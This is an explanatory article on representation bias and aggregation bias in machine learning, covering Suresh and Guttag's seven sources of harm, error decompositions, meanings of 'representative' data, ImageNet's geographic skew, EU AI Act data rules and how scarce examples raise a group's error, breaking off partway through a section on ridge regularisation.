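# Representation bias and aggregation bias in machine learning: definitions, sources and how they differ

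## How a model learns from data, and where bias can enter

Representation bias and aggregation bias can each make a machine-learning model work less well for some groups of people than for others. Representation bias arises when the data used to develop a model include too few cases from a group. Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one rule to groups that need different rules. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) is the usual reference for both terms.

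"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" begins with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks, using the records of past patients at a hospital and labels that show whether and when each patient had one. The model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that the records contain too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians trains a model on résumés and the ratings that people gave to candidates. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He too collects many more examples of women, but the model behaves as before.

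The two models fail in much the same way, but for different reasons. The heart-attack model lacked examples, so adding more helped. The hiring model learned from ratings that reflected human opinion rather than real ability. Every new résumé came with the same kind of rating, so more data could only teach the model to reproduce those ratings more closely. The story is invented and does not show how common either fault is. Neither case illustrates aggregation bias, in which a model has plenty of examples and sound labels but still errs because it applies a single rule to groups that need different ones.

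### Learning from examples

Both models are products of supervised learning, the standard way of making a predictor from data. It starts with a set of past cases, each with an input and a label. The input, X, is the information the model will use to make a prediction, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and occupation. The label, Y, is the thing to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid. Someone has recorded the label for each past case, and the model predicts it for new cases, where it isn't yet known.

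Two probability distributions describe the population that such cases come from. P(X) describes how often different inputs occur, such as how many applicants are young and how many have large debts. P(Y|X), the conditional distribution, gives the probability of each outcome for cases with inputs X, such as the fraction of applicants with a given income and debt who repay. The goal of training is for the model to learn this conditional distribution.

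Groups can differ in the distribution of their inputs or in the distribution of outcomes given those inputs. Two groups may have very different incomes but repay at the same rate at any given income, so one rule can in principle serve both. If they have the same incomes but repay at different rates at each income, a single rule based on income alone must be wrong for at least one of them. Aggregation bias concerns this second kind of difference. Representation bias concerns how many examples each group contributes, whether or not the groups differ.

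To train a model, a developer first picks a family of candidate rules, for example all straight lines, or all possible settings of a neural network of a given design. The developer also picks a loss function, which scores a prediction against the true label. For numerical outcomes a common choice is squared error, (Y − f(X))², where f is the rule. The ideal rule would minimise the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution of cases:

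R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows the distribution (Neal, 2019, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*). Training therefore minimises the average loss over the n recorded examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes this average, which is a property of one finite sample, from the risk, which is a property of the population.

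A flexible rule can fit its sample too closely, including the sample's accidental patterns, and then do badly on new cases. This is called overfitting. To detect it, developers hold back test data that they don't use in training. In the loan-approval system that Suresh and Guttag use as a running example, developers might divide a dataset of 1,000 people into 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

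A low overall error can hide a high error on a small group. A model's group error is its average loss on the members of one group, and its overall error is the sum of the group errors, each weighted by the group's share of the cases. Suppose a group makes up 5% of applicants, and a model misclassifies 40% of them but only 4% of everyone else. The overall error is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8%. Training minimises the same kind of weighted sum, so the small group has little influence on the choice of rule. The group's error is also hard to measure precisely. In a test set of 300 people, about 15 would come from the group, so a single extra mistake would raise its measured error rate by almost seven percentage points.

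The choice of loss also matters, because a model can treat two groups equally on one measure and very unequally on another. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) compare groups on several measures, including squared error, the share of wrong answers, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The heart-attack story concerns the false negative rate, which is the share of real heart attacks that the model misses.

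"Population" can refer to three different groups here. The target population is the people or cases a dataset should describe. For the loan system, a team might choose everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan, or everyone with a credit card. The development sample is the cases the team collects and uses to build and test the model. The use population is the people or cases the finished model is applied to. These groups may not match. Data that represent Boston well, in Suresh and Guttag's example, may represent Indianapolis poorly, and thirty-year-old data from Boston may no longer represent the city. Because the test data come from the development sample, a good test score is evidence about the use population only to the extent that the development sample resembles it.

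### The three parts of a group's error

For squared error there is an exact way to divide up what goes wrong for a group. Let b(X) be the best possible prediction for members of the group with inputs X, which under squared error is simply their average outcome. Let f(X) be the prediction of the model that one particular training sample produced. Now imagine drawing many training samples of the same size, fitting a model to each, and averaging the predictions; call this average m(X). Taking expectations over the group's members and over training samples,

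group error = E[(Y − b(X))²] + E[(b(X) − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

The formula comes from writing Y − f as (Y − b) + (b − m) + (m − f) and squaring the sum. The cross terms vanish on average because b is the mean of the outcomes at each input and m is the mean of the fitted models. In *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, Brown and Ali (2024) state the formula for a whole population and trace its use in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues. Chen and colleagues give the version for separate groups.

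In order, the three terms are:

- Irreducible error, or noise: people with identical recorded inputs still have different outcomes, and no rule based on those inputs can tell them apart.
- Approximation error: even with unlimited data the fitted model departs from the group's best rule, as a straight line departs from a curve however many points one adds.
- Estimation error: the sample is limited, and another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model.

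Suppose a group's outcomes at a given input have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. Models fitted to different samples make predictions there with a mean of 7 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 4 + (10 − 7)² + 1 = 14. If the mean prediction stays at 7 as the sample grows, unlimited data would remove the variance in the predictions and reduce the expected squared error to 13.

Chen and colleagues suggest a remedy for each term. If two groups differ mainly in estimation error, the cause may be unequal sample sizes, and more examples from the worse-off group may help. A difference in approximation error indicates that the chosen family of rules is not flexible enough to fit both groups well. A difference in irreducible error requires new variables, since neither a different model nor more data with the same inputs can remove it. In practice, the terms are hard to measure, especially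 the first two.

A middle term near zero in the formula does not prove that the model family suits the group. Brown and Ali show that the last two terms are not in general the same as another division of error, which compares the best possible rule with the best rule in the chosen family, and that rule with the fitted model. Many writers treat the two divisions as interchangeable, and the survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explicitly equates them. They can differ because a limited sample can shift the average model m as well as scatter the individual models around it, and the shift appears in the middle term. The two divisions agree for ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, but can differ greatly for other methods. In an experiment with regression trees, which predict by a series of yes-or-no splits, the middle term fell to zero although no tree of the permitted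 depth could express the true rule, because the average of many trees was better than any one of them.

When the loss counts only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the error is no longer a plain sum of bias, variance and noise, so Chen and colleagues add weights to the sum. Where the typical model gives the wrong answer, variation between models lowers the error, because a model that differs from the typical one may give the right answer.

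Neal measured approximation and estimation error in neural networks of increasing width and found that both fell, although textbooks often say that a more flexible model lowers the first and raises the second. Using a wider network to fit several groups better therefore does not necessarily increase estimation error.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Statisticians call the middle term of the formula squared bias and the last term variance. Bias in this sense is a mathematical quantity with no moral content, whereas in "representation bias" and "aggregation bias" the word means a source of harm. Aggregation bias shows up mainly in the squared bias term, but the shortage of examples behind representation bias shows up largely in the variance.

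*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) returns to an older definition of bias from research methodology, as systematic error, which a larger sample cannot reduce. Under that definition, there is no bias when a group is small but fairly sampled. Suresh and Guttag still count this as representation bias, though they admit that the word "bias" is overloaded and that they use it mainly because others did before them.

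The word "bias" has several meanings in artificial intelligence research. For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles into 18 topics, then examined what "bias" meant in each. In some topics it meant an adjustable number inside a neural network, in others a systematic error of prediction, and in others a social harm. Some of this variety arises because unrelated concepts share the word. The search included any relevant article with "bias" in its title, abstract or keywords, including work on a distortion in medical scans called a "bias field". The survey is still good evidence that readers cannot infer the meaning from the word alone.

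The international standard ISO/IEC 24027 defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", according to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024). This definition describes a result without specifying its cause. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) distinguishes bias in the process that produces a model from bias in the finished model, and notes that the first may or may not lead to the second. Representation bias and aggregation bias occur in the process and can lead to unequal error between groups, which can also have other causes.

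### Seven sources of harm, from the world to the decision

Suresh and Guttag describe the steps from the real world to a decision as a chain of functions. The chain starts with X and Y, which here mean the real characteristics and outcomes of the target population. Developers can rarely observe these directly. A sampling function s selects the development sample. A measurement function r turns the real characteristics into recorded features X′, and a second measurement function t turns the real outcome into a recorded label Y′. Training produces the learned function f, which maps X′ to Y′. An evaluation function k scores f on test data or on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset that developers use to compare models. A function h then combines the prediction with any outside information to produce a decision d. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that in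 the simplest case the decision rule is a threshold, which approves everyone whose score exceeds a fixed value.

Each of the seven sources attaches to a link in this chain.

1. Historical bias lies in X and Y themselves: even perfect sampling and measurement record a world that a model may do harm by reproducing. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from large bodies of text, associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
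2. Representation bias enters with the choice of target population or with s, when the development sample under-represents part of the population and the model then does badly for some of the people who meet it. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it is worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan.
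3. Measurement bias enters with r or t, when the recorded features or labels are poor substitutes for the real thing, or better substitutes in one group than in another. Tools that predict reoffending use arrests as a substitute for crimes, and heavier policing of minority communities changes how often a crime there leads to an arrest.
4. Aggregation bias is a limitation of f that comes from assuming the same P(Y′|X′) in every group. A language tool built for Twitter as a whole misreads the posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where an apparent threat may be a line from a local rapper.
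5. Learning bias enters with the way training optimises f, when a modelling choice widens the gaps in performance between different examples. Pruning a neural network to make it more compact can do most damage on examples with rare attributes, because the reduced network keeps what it needs for the frequent ones.
6. Evaluation bias enters with k or with the data that k uses, when a benchmark does not resemble the use population. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in Adience and IJB-A, two common benchmarks of faces, so commercial systems could fail on them and still score well.
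7. Deployment bias enters with h, when people use a model for something other than the problem it was built to solve. Courts have used scores that estimate the risk of a future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be.

The first version of the taxonomy, in Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), had six sources of bias and did not include learning bias. It also marked the recorded data and the learned function with hats rather than primes, so later papers may use different notation depending on which version they cite.

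The letters help show which repairs can fix which faults. In the opening story, both colleagues changed s by collecting data on more women. This addressed the medical researcher's problem, which was in s. Her co-worker's problem remained because it was in t, the step from real ability to a human rating, and every additional case passed through the same t. Sampling cannot fix problems that arise outside it, but historical bias is a partial exception because a team can deliberately over-sample or under-sample so that the dataset no longer mirrors the world.

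For representation bias, Suresh and Guttag warn that choosing other features or changing the training objective may be misguided. For aggregation bias, they suggest letting the function f differ between groups, or transforming the data so that one function fits every group. They think methods that ignore group membership will probably not help. They base these claims on the structure of the pipeline and ran no experiments to test them. They also chose not to include a checklist of remedies, to avoid suggesting that a general set of solutions exists.

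One system can have several of these faults at once. For example, in 2019 Suresh and Guttag judged that the commercial face-analysis tools had probably failed because the training data included too few dark-skinned women, while unrepresentative benchmarks had hidden the failures. Representation and aggregation bias also combine when one rule has to serve two groups and one group supplies most of the data, because training will fit the rule to the larger group. Learning bias can further worsen results for a group that is already scarce in the data.

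In some cases the label is arguable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which still uses the 2021 taxonomy of bias, gives a farming advisory as an example of aggregation bias. The advisory is calibrated on the irrigated plains of Punjab and is wrong for Vidarbha, where farmers depend on rain. If the developers had no data from Vidarbha, the failure looks just like the Boston and Indianapolis case, which counts as representation bias. It would clearly be aggregation bias if they had ample data from both regions and still fitted one rule to both.

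### Other ways of sorting the same problems

The best-known alternative, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), lists 23 kinds of bias and places them on the links of a loop that runs from data to algorithm to user and back to data. On a search engine, for example, users click mostly on the top results, the clicks become data, and the next ranking inherits the pattern. Suresh and Guttag also acknowledge that decisions feed back into later data, but the loop makes this feedback central. The loop is less helpful for deciding which part of a single model to repair, and Mehrabi and colleagues stress that their definitions are intertwined.

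Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski follow the stages of a research project, from the literature review to publication, and identify over forty possible sources of bias. Their list suits a team checking its own conduct because it includes errors made before any work with data begins, such as citing only studies that support one's position. In medicine, *Bias by Design?* (2025) compares the terms used in nine papers and finds rough agreement on three stages: data, model development and implementation. The individual categories match less closely. "Institutional bias", for instance, can be read as a mixture of historical and aggregation bias.

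Coarser schemes divide sources of bias into data and algorithm, and they clearly differ from one another. The table sets the seven sources beside three such groupings. The phases come from *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, the project stages from Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, and the themes from Jarrahi and colleagues.

| Source of harm | Link in the chain | Phase | Project stage | Theme in the literature |
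|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | X and Y | Data generation | Data collection | Data; social and ethical |
| Representation | Target population, s | Data generation | Data collection | Data; social and ethical |
| Measurement | r, t | Data generation | Data collection | Data; algorithmic |
| Aggregation | Assumption behind f | Development and deployment | Model selection and training | Algorithmic; application-specific |
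| Learning | Optimisation of f | Development and deployment | Not listed | Not listed |
| Evaluation | k and its data | Development and deployment | Interpretation of results | Algorithmic; application-specific |
| Deployment | h | Development and deployment | Not listed | Application-specific; social and ethical |

"Algorithmic bias" is the label used least consistently. Jarrahi and colleagues use it for a theme that includes measurement, aggregation and evaluation bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski list it and aggregation bias as separate items within the same stage. Mehrabi and colleagues use it only for bias that is absent from the input data and that the algorithm itself adds, and they discuss aggregation bias under bias in data.

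Aggregation bias can reasonably be classed as a problem with the data or with the model. The difference between two groups' conditional distributions exists in the world and will be visible in good data, but whoever builds the model decides to fit one function to both groups. Classing the bias only as a data problem is risky in practice, because a developer who is told that the data are at fault will usually collect more. If the new data have the same mix of groups and the model keeps the same form, the approximation error will not change.

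## Representation bias: when a group counts as under-represented

Suresh and Guttag's 2021 definition of representation bias has two conditions. The development sample must under-represent some part of the population, and the resulting model must then generalise poorly to part of the use population, meaning that it performs badly on new cases from that part. The definition excludes a group that is scarce in the data if the model performs well on it, and a group on which the model performs badly for an unrelated reason, such as faulty labels. It sets no threshold for how few cases count as under-representation or how much worse the model has to perform.

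Suresh and Guttag give the same two conditions in a summary in their 2019 paper, but their detailed account concerns only the data. In that account, representation bias arises when the training data contain too few examples from some part of the input space, and the model's greater uncertainty about that part is a consequence of the bias. The shortage can be in the inputs, the labels or both.

A part of the input space need not correspond to a social group. Suppose a loan dataset contains few women, but their incomes and debts resemble those of the men. If a model uses only income and debt, the data then contains plenty of similar cases for every woman who applies. Conversely, applicants with extremely large debts may be scarce in the data without forming a recognized social group.

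### Three ways a shortage arises

Representation bias can arise when the target population differs from the use population, as when a team applies a model built on Boston data in Indianapolis. This can happen even when the sampling is faultless, because the team chose the wrong population to sample.

A group can also be under-represented because it is a small minority of a well-chosen target population. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset meant to describe adults aged 18 to 40, of whom pregnant people may make up 5%. Even if developers sample perfectly and use the model on the same population, the model will probably be less reliable for pregnant people because it has less data on them.

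Finally, the sampling may reach some people more easily than others. Data on an infectious disease may cover only the patients whose illness seemed serious enough for further tests. Data from smartphone apps miss many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to find and repair under-representation, adds that people may decide for themselves whether to be in the sample. If a questionnaire asks whether people like answering questionnaires and only 10% reply, nearly all the replies may be positive, but they are poor evidence about the other 90%.

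Only uneven sampling is sampling bias in the statistical sense. Let P be the true distribution of cases and P̂ the distribution in the training data. Statisticians speak of selection bias when the two differ, meaning that a measure of their divergence, D(P̂‖P), is greater than zero. (The 2019 paper prints "≥ 0", which is true of any two distributions, but the explanation beside it makes clear that "> 0" is intended.) If pregnant people make up 5% of both the population and the data, they contribute nothing to the divergence. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about 50 of them, and the mean of such a sample would, on average, equal the population mean.

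Repairing the shortage can therefore create sampling bias. If the team recruits pregnant people until they make up half of the sample, the data no longer match the population's proportions, but the model has far more pregnant people to learn from. Survey statisticians can collect enough data on a small group and still represent the population. As Chasalow and Levy (2021) explain in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, the sampling theory that developed from a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman allows unequal chances of selection, provided that the statistician knows them and can use them to weight the results. One American study of suicide attempts, for example, over-sampled Black people, Hispanic people and adults aged 18 to 24, then weighted the results to match the population.

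Some authors don't use the term for all three causes. In *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeat the 2021 definition but use a separate term, "population bias", for a mismatch between the patients in the data and the intended patients. One of their examples is a model that makes more errors for African Americans because White Americans dominate its training data. Suresh and Guttag would call this representation bias.

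### The geography of ImageNet

Suresh and Guttag's figures for ImageNet come from *No Classification without Representation* by Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017). The team estimated each picture's country of origin from the surrounding text and details of its web address. About 45% of the pictures they could place came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Those pictures were part of a 2011 release of 14 million images, but Suresh and Guttag apply the shares to the smaller set of 1.2 million images used to train the study's classifier.

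Open Images, a second public collection with about 9 million pictures, had a similar skew. Of the roughly 2 million pictures whose country of origin the team could identify, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe.

To see whether the skew mattered, the team asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched given labels, from communities they identified with. It then ran two existing classifiers, one trained on each collection, on these pictures. Both gave the label "bridegroom" a much lower likelihood for the Hyderabad pictures than for pictures in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the Indian bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour. On a separate set of web pictures sorted by country, the Open Images classifier was less consistent for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan than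 for those from the United States and Australia.

The study shows a skew in the data and a gap in performance, but it does not prove that the skew caused the gap, because the team did not retrain the classifiers on more Indian pictures. For some labels, the likelihoods were similar in every country. Shankar and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data represented those labels better, but the objects may look much the same everywhere. The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because the team found its test pictures with web search and another classifier, which may have missed the pictures hardest for software to recognise. The classifiers use a network design from 2015, so the results do not show how large the gap is in current vision models.

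The cause of the shortage is debatable. Suresh and Guttag take ImageNet's target population to be "all natural images" and attribute the shortage to uneven sampling. Shankar and colleagues point out that researchers built ImageNet and Open Images for specific purposes, and that problems may arise only when people later use them for other purposes. On that view, the problem is a mismatch between the target population and the use population, and the people who reused the data are responsible.

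### Three meanings of "representative"

Whether a group is under-represented in a dataset depends on what counts as a representative sample. Chasalow and Levy show that statisticians have argued over this since the 1890s and that "representative" still has no single meaning. Three meanings matter most for training data.

A sample can be representative because each group's share in the data equals its share in the population. It can also be representative because every group has an equal share. Chasalow and Levy give the example of "user-representative sets", a phrase Buolamwini and Raji coined for datasets with equal numbers from each distinct subgroup of a system's users. Or it can be representative because it contains enough cases of every kind, whatever their shares.

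Shahbazi and colleagues give formal versions of the last two. Their "representation rate" compares the number of cases n in every pair of groups i and j, and requires

nᵢ / nⱼ ≥ τ

for a chosen threshold τ between 0 and 1, where 1 means exactly equal numbers. Their "coverage" is a simple count of the cases that belong to a group, which must reach a threshold k. The table applies each meaning to the dataset in which pregnant people are 5% of the target population.

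| Meaning of "representative" | Requirement | Pregnant people needed in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | Same shares as in the population | 50 |
| Equal shares | Ratio between groups of at least τ | 500 if τ = 1; 445 if τ = 0.8 |
| Enough cases of every kind | At least k cases from each group | 100 if k = 100 |

A larger random sample can meet the coverage requirement while still mirroring the population. In a sample of 2,000 adults, about 100 would be pregnant. Increasing the sample size cannot be expected to equalize the groups' shares, because the share of pregnant people will stay near 5%.

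The difficulty with coverage is choosing k. Shahbazi and colleagues mention rules of thumb of about 30 cases, or 20 to 50 for each minority group, but stress that the right number depends on the application. The rule of 30 comes from the theory of how sample averages behave. It may be adequate for estimating one average, but there is no reason to expect it to be enough for a neural network learning to recognise a disease from scans.

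"Coverage" can also mean something else. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, use the word for a sample that includes the variety of the population, and propose to measure it partly by entropy:

C = −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the share of the sample that belongs to group i. Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, and it depends only on the shares, so a sample of ten men and ten women scores the same as one of 10,000 men and 10,000 women. Entropy is useful for detecting a skew, but it cannot show whether any group has enough cases.

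Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also examined how dataset creators describe their work. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of the 2021 machine-learning conference NeurIPS, 66 used the idea of coverage and 15 used the idea of mirroring the population, with some using more than one idea. Ten called their data representative without giving any justification.

Representation bias fits the third meaning best, that a group is under-represented when the dataset has too few of its cases for the model to perform well on it. Matching the population isn't sufficient, because a random sample mirrors the 5% minority perfectly and Suresh and Guttag still count it as under-represented. Equal shares aren't necessary, since a group that supplies a tenth of a very large dataset may have all the cases the model needs. Developers can only tell how many cases are enough from the model's performance.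 This threatens to make the definition circular, because poor performance is the evidence of a shortage and the shortage is then used to explain the poor performance. A developer can avoid the circle by checking whether more cases of the same kind reduce the group's error, as they did in the story of the heart-attack model.

Chasalow and Levy observe that writers use "representation bias" both for a sample whose group proportions differ from the population's and for worse performance on small groups in a proportionate sample. When the term is undefined, a reader needs to know which meaning the writer intends, because random sampling corrects only the first problem.

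### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, what counts as "representative" data is becoming a legal question. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current wording, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), training, validation and testing data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. Developers must take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires.

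Article 10 does not define "representative" and sets no ratio or minimum number. It is most naturally read as requiring enough cases of every relevant kind, judged against the use population. The word "sufficiently" suggests a threshold, and the article does not require equal shares. The phrase about statistical properties leaves room for mirroring the population's proportions where the purpose depends on it, for instance in a system that estimates how common a disease is. The rule about the setting directly addresses the Boston and Indianapolis problem. A developer may meet these standards with a combination of datasets, so gaps in one dataset are not automatically a breach.

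Developers must also examine their data for biases and gaps. To count the members of a group, they need to know who belongs to it, but EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved an existing exception for detecting and correcting bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It also extended the exception, which had covered only providers of high-risk systems, to users of those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary for this purpose, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The amendment did not change the wording on representative data.

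The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are in force and have moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. As of December 2026, developers therefore do not yet have to comply with Article 10.

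### Hard cases

A model can work well on a kind of case that was absent from its training data. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers decided whether a point on a picture lay inside the outline of a cat. The researchers removed all the points in one patch of the picture from the training data, which otherwise consisted of randomly chosen points. When the patch contained an ear, the classifiers drew the outline straight across the gap. They assigned 54% of the cat's points in the patch to the background, compared with less than 5% over the whole picture. When the patch lay far from the outline, however, performance inside it differed from overall performance by only about 4%.

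The patch was equally empty in both cases, but under the 2021 definition only the missing ear is representation bias, because the model failed only in that case. The detailed 2019 account counts both cases as representation bias. The approach of Shahbazi and colleagues does too, because it treats representation bias as a property of a dataset regardless of its later use, though they say a shortage far from the boundary is unlikely to matter.

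The 2021 definition is closer to what matters to the people affected, but harder to apply. A group that is missing from the development sample is also missing from the test data taken from that sample, so a developer needs outside data to show that the model works well for the group. Counting cases requires no such data, so it makes sense to treat a low count as a warning, even though some warnings will be false.

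A model can serve one of two groups poorly even when each supplies half of the data. A dataset of ten people from each group is balanced but far too small for most purposes. Equal numbers can also leave one group under-represented if its cases are more varied. Shahbazi and colleagues note that gaps in the data do more damage where outcomes change sharply with the inputs, so a group whose outcomes change in this way may need more than half of the data. Other failures, such as aggregation bias, do not depend on the number of people from each group. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag gave the example of HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. They argued that a single model for predicting complications would be unlikely to be the best model for any group, even with equal representation.

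A dataset can also be balanced on each attribute and still lack a subgroup. For example, a collection of 500 photographs of light-skinned women and 500 of dark-skinned men is balanced by sex and by skin tone but contains no dark-skinned women. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 project to balance the demographics of ImageNet, which could balance only one attribute at a time because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in some categories.

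The number of subgroups grows quickly as attributes are combined. In an example from Shahbazi and colleagues, two genders, four racial categories and two marital statuses make 16 combinations. If each combination needs 100 cases, the dataset needs at least 1,600 records. If the rarest combination makes up 0.5% of the population, a random sample would need about 20,000 records to include 100 cases of it. Some combinations, such as pregnant men in a medical dataset, may be meaningless, and Shahbazi and colleagues want a person to rule them out. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every variable at once, so somebody has to choose which variables count. A claim that a dataset is representative is therefore incomplete unless the groups are named.

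### Class imbalance, evaluation bias and representational harm

Class imbalance usually means a shortage of one label, such as "heart attack", rather than of one group. Either shortage can occur without the other. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records, half of them from women. Only 200 records show a heart attack, and only 20 of those are women's. Women are well represented overall and heart attacks are rare for everyone, but the most serious shortage is of women with heart attacks. A developer who counted only women, or only heart attacks, would miss it. The 2019 account of representation bias includes such cases because it also covers shortages of labels. Chasalow and Levy use "class imbalance" for small groups as well, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which shortage a writer means.

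Evaluation bias is in the test data, so correcting it does not correct representation bias. Adding pictures of dark-skinned women to a benchmark can reveal a trained model's errors and give developers a reason to fix them, but it does not improve the model itself. The two biases often occur together because developers usually take their training and test data from the same sample.

Representational harm has a similar name to representation bias, but it is a type of damage. Suresh and Guttag take the term from a 2017 paper by Barocas and colleagues, who distinguish it from allocative harm. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources, such as a loan, from certain people, and representational harm when it stigmatises or stereotypes them. Representation bias can lead to either. StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic faces, produces white faces more often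 than faces of people of colour, and Shahbazi and colleagues trace this to its training data.

Representational harm can also occur when the data are accurate. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its results would match that figure but might still reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag class this as historical bias. Shahbazi and colleagues, who use a similar example, list historical bias among the causes of representation bias, so the same search results can be classed as either.

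## How too few examples raise a group's error

A model can estimate a coefficient only from examples that carry information about it. If few examples carry information about the coefficients that a group's predictions depend on, those predictions will be unreliable. For a linear rule fitted by least squares, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly. We can also do this when one rule is right for everyone, so that there is no aggregation bias.

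### One rule, two groups

Suppose that each person has 20 numerical features, and that the outcome is the same weighted sum of them for everyone, plus random noise with a variance of 1:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + β₂₀X₂₀ + noise

Of 20 features, only the first ten vary in group A and only the last ten vary in group B, and the others are zero. Each feature that varies has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, independently of the rest. A developer collects 1,000 examples, 900 from A and 100 from B, and fits one model with 20 coefficients.

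B's examples provide no information about the first ten coefficients, because those coefficients are always multiplied by zero in B's examples. Likewise, A's examples provide no information about the last ten. The single fit is therefore equivalent to two separate fits, with ten coefficients estimated from 900 examples and the other ten from 100.

Each estimated coefficient misses its true value by a random amount with a variance of about σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples in which the feature varies. A prediction adds up d such misses, each multiplied by a feature with a variance of 1. The squared error this adds to the noise is therefore, on average,

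excess error ≈ σ²d/n

The excess error is 10/900 = 0.011 for A and 10/100 = 0.10 for B. All of it is estimation error, because least squares gets the coefficients right on average. Adding the irreducible error of 1 brings the groups' total errors to 1.011 and 1.10, which differ by only about 9% even though the excess errors differ ninefold.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when examples are very scarce. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact value for normally distributed features as σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 100 examples from B this is 0.112, close to the approximation. With 20 examples it is 1.11, more than double the approximate 0.5. Mourtada also proves that no other method has a lower worst-case error than least squares when the true coefficients could take any values, so a developer can improve on least squares only by knowing or assuming something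 about the coefficients.

If B's members vary on the same ten features as A's, every example helps estimate every coefficient that matters, and the excess error is 10/1,000 = 0.01 for both groups, however the examples are split between them. If B shares only five of its ten features with A, its excess error is 5/1,000 + 5/100 = 0.055.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, give a formula that covers all these cases. If Σ_B describes how B's features vary, and X_A and X_B are the tables of features for the two groups' examples, then

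excess error for B = σ² × trace[Σ_B (X_AᵀX_A + X_BᵀX_B)⁻¹]

In effect, the formula divides B's variation in each direction by the total variation in the pooled data in that direction. In one family of cases where both groups follow the same rule, the team found that a larger group's data always helped a smaller group less when the two groups' features varied differently. A smaller group's data helped a larger group more when their features varied differently.

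Scarcity therefore raises a group's error only where predictions for that group depend on information that the other groups' examples do not contain. In the 20-feature example, B needs new examples rather than more weight in the training objective. Fitting one set of coefficients does not constrain the other, so counting each of B's existing examples nine times would leave the fitted rule unchanged.

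### How a penalty shrinks the smaller group's coefficients

Developers often steady a model's estimates by penalising large coefficients, a practice called regularisation. Ridge regression, a common form, minimises

Σ(Y − f(X))² + λΣβⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that the penalty has the same effect as adding artificial examples whose outcome is zero. With 20 features and λ = 100 there would be 20 of them, one for each feature, lying ten units from zero on that feature. Each pulls its coefficient towards zero with the weight of 100 ordinary examples.

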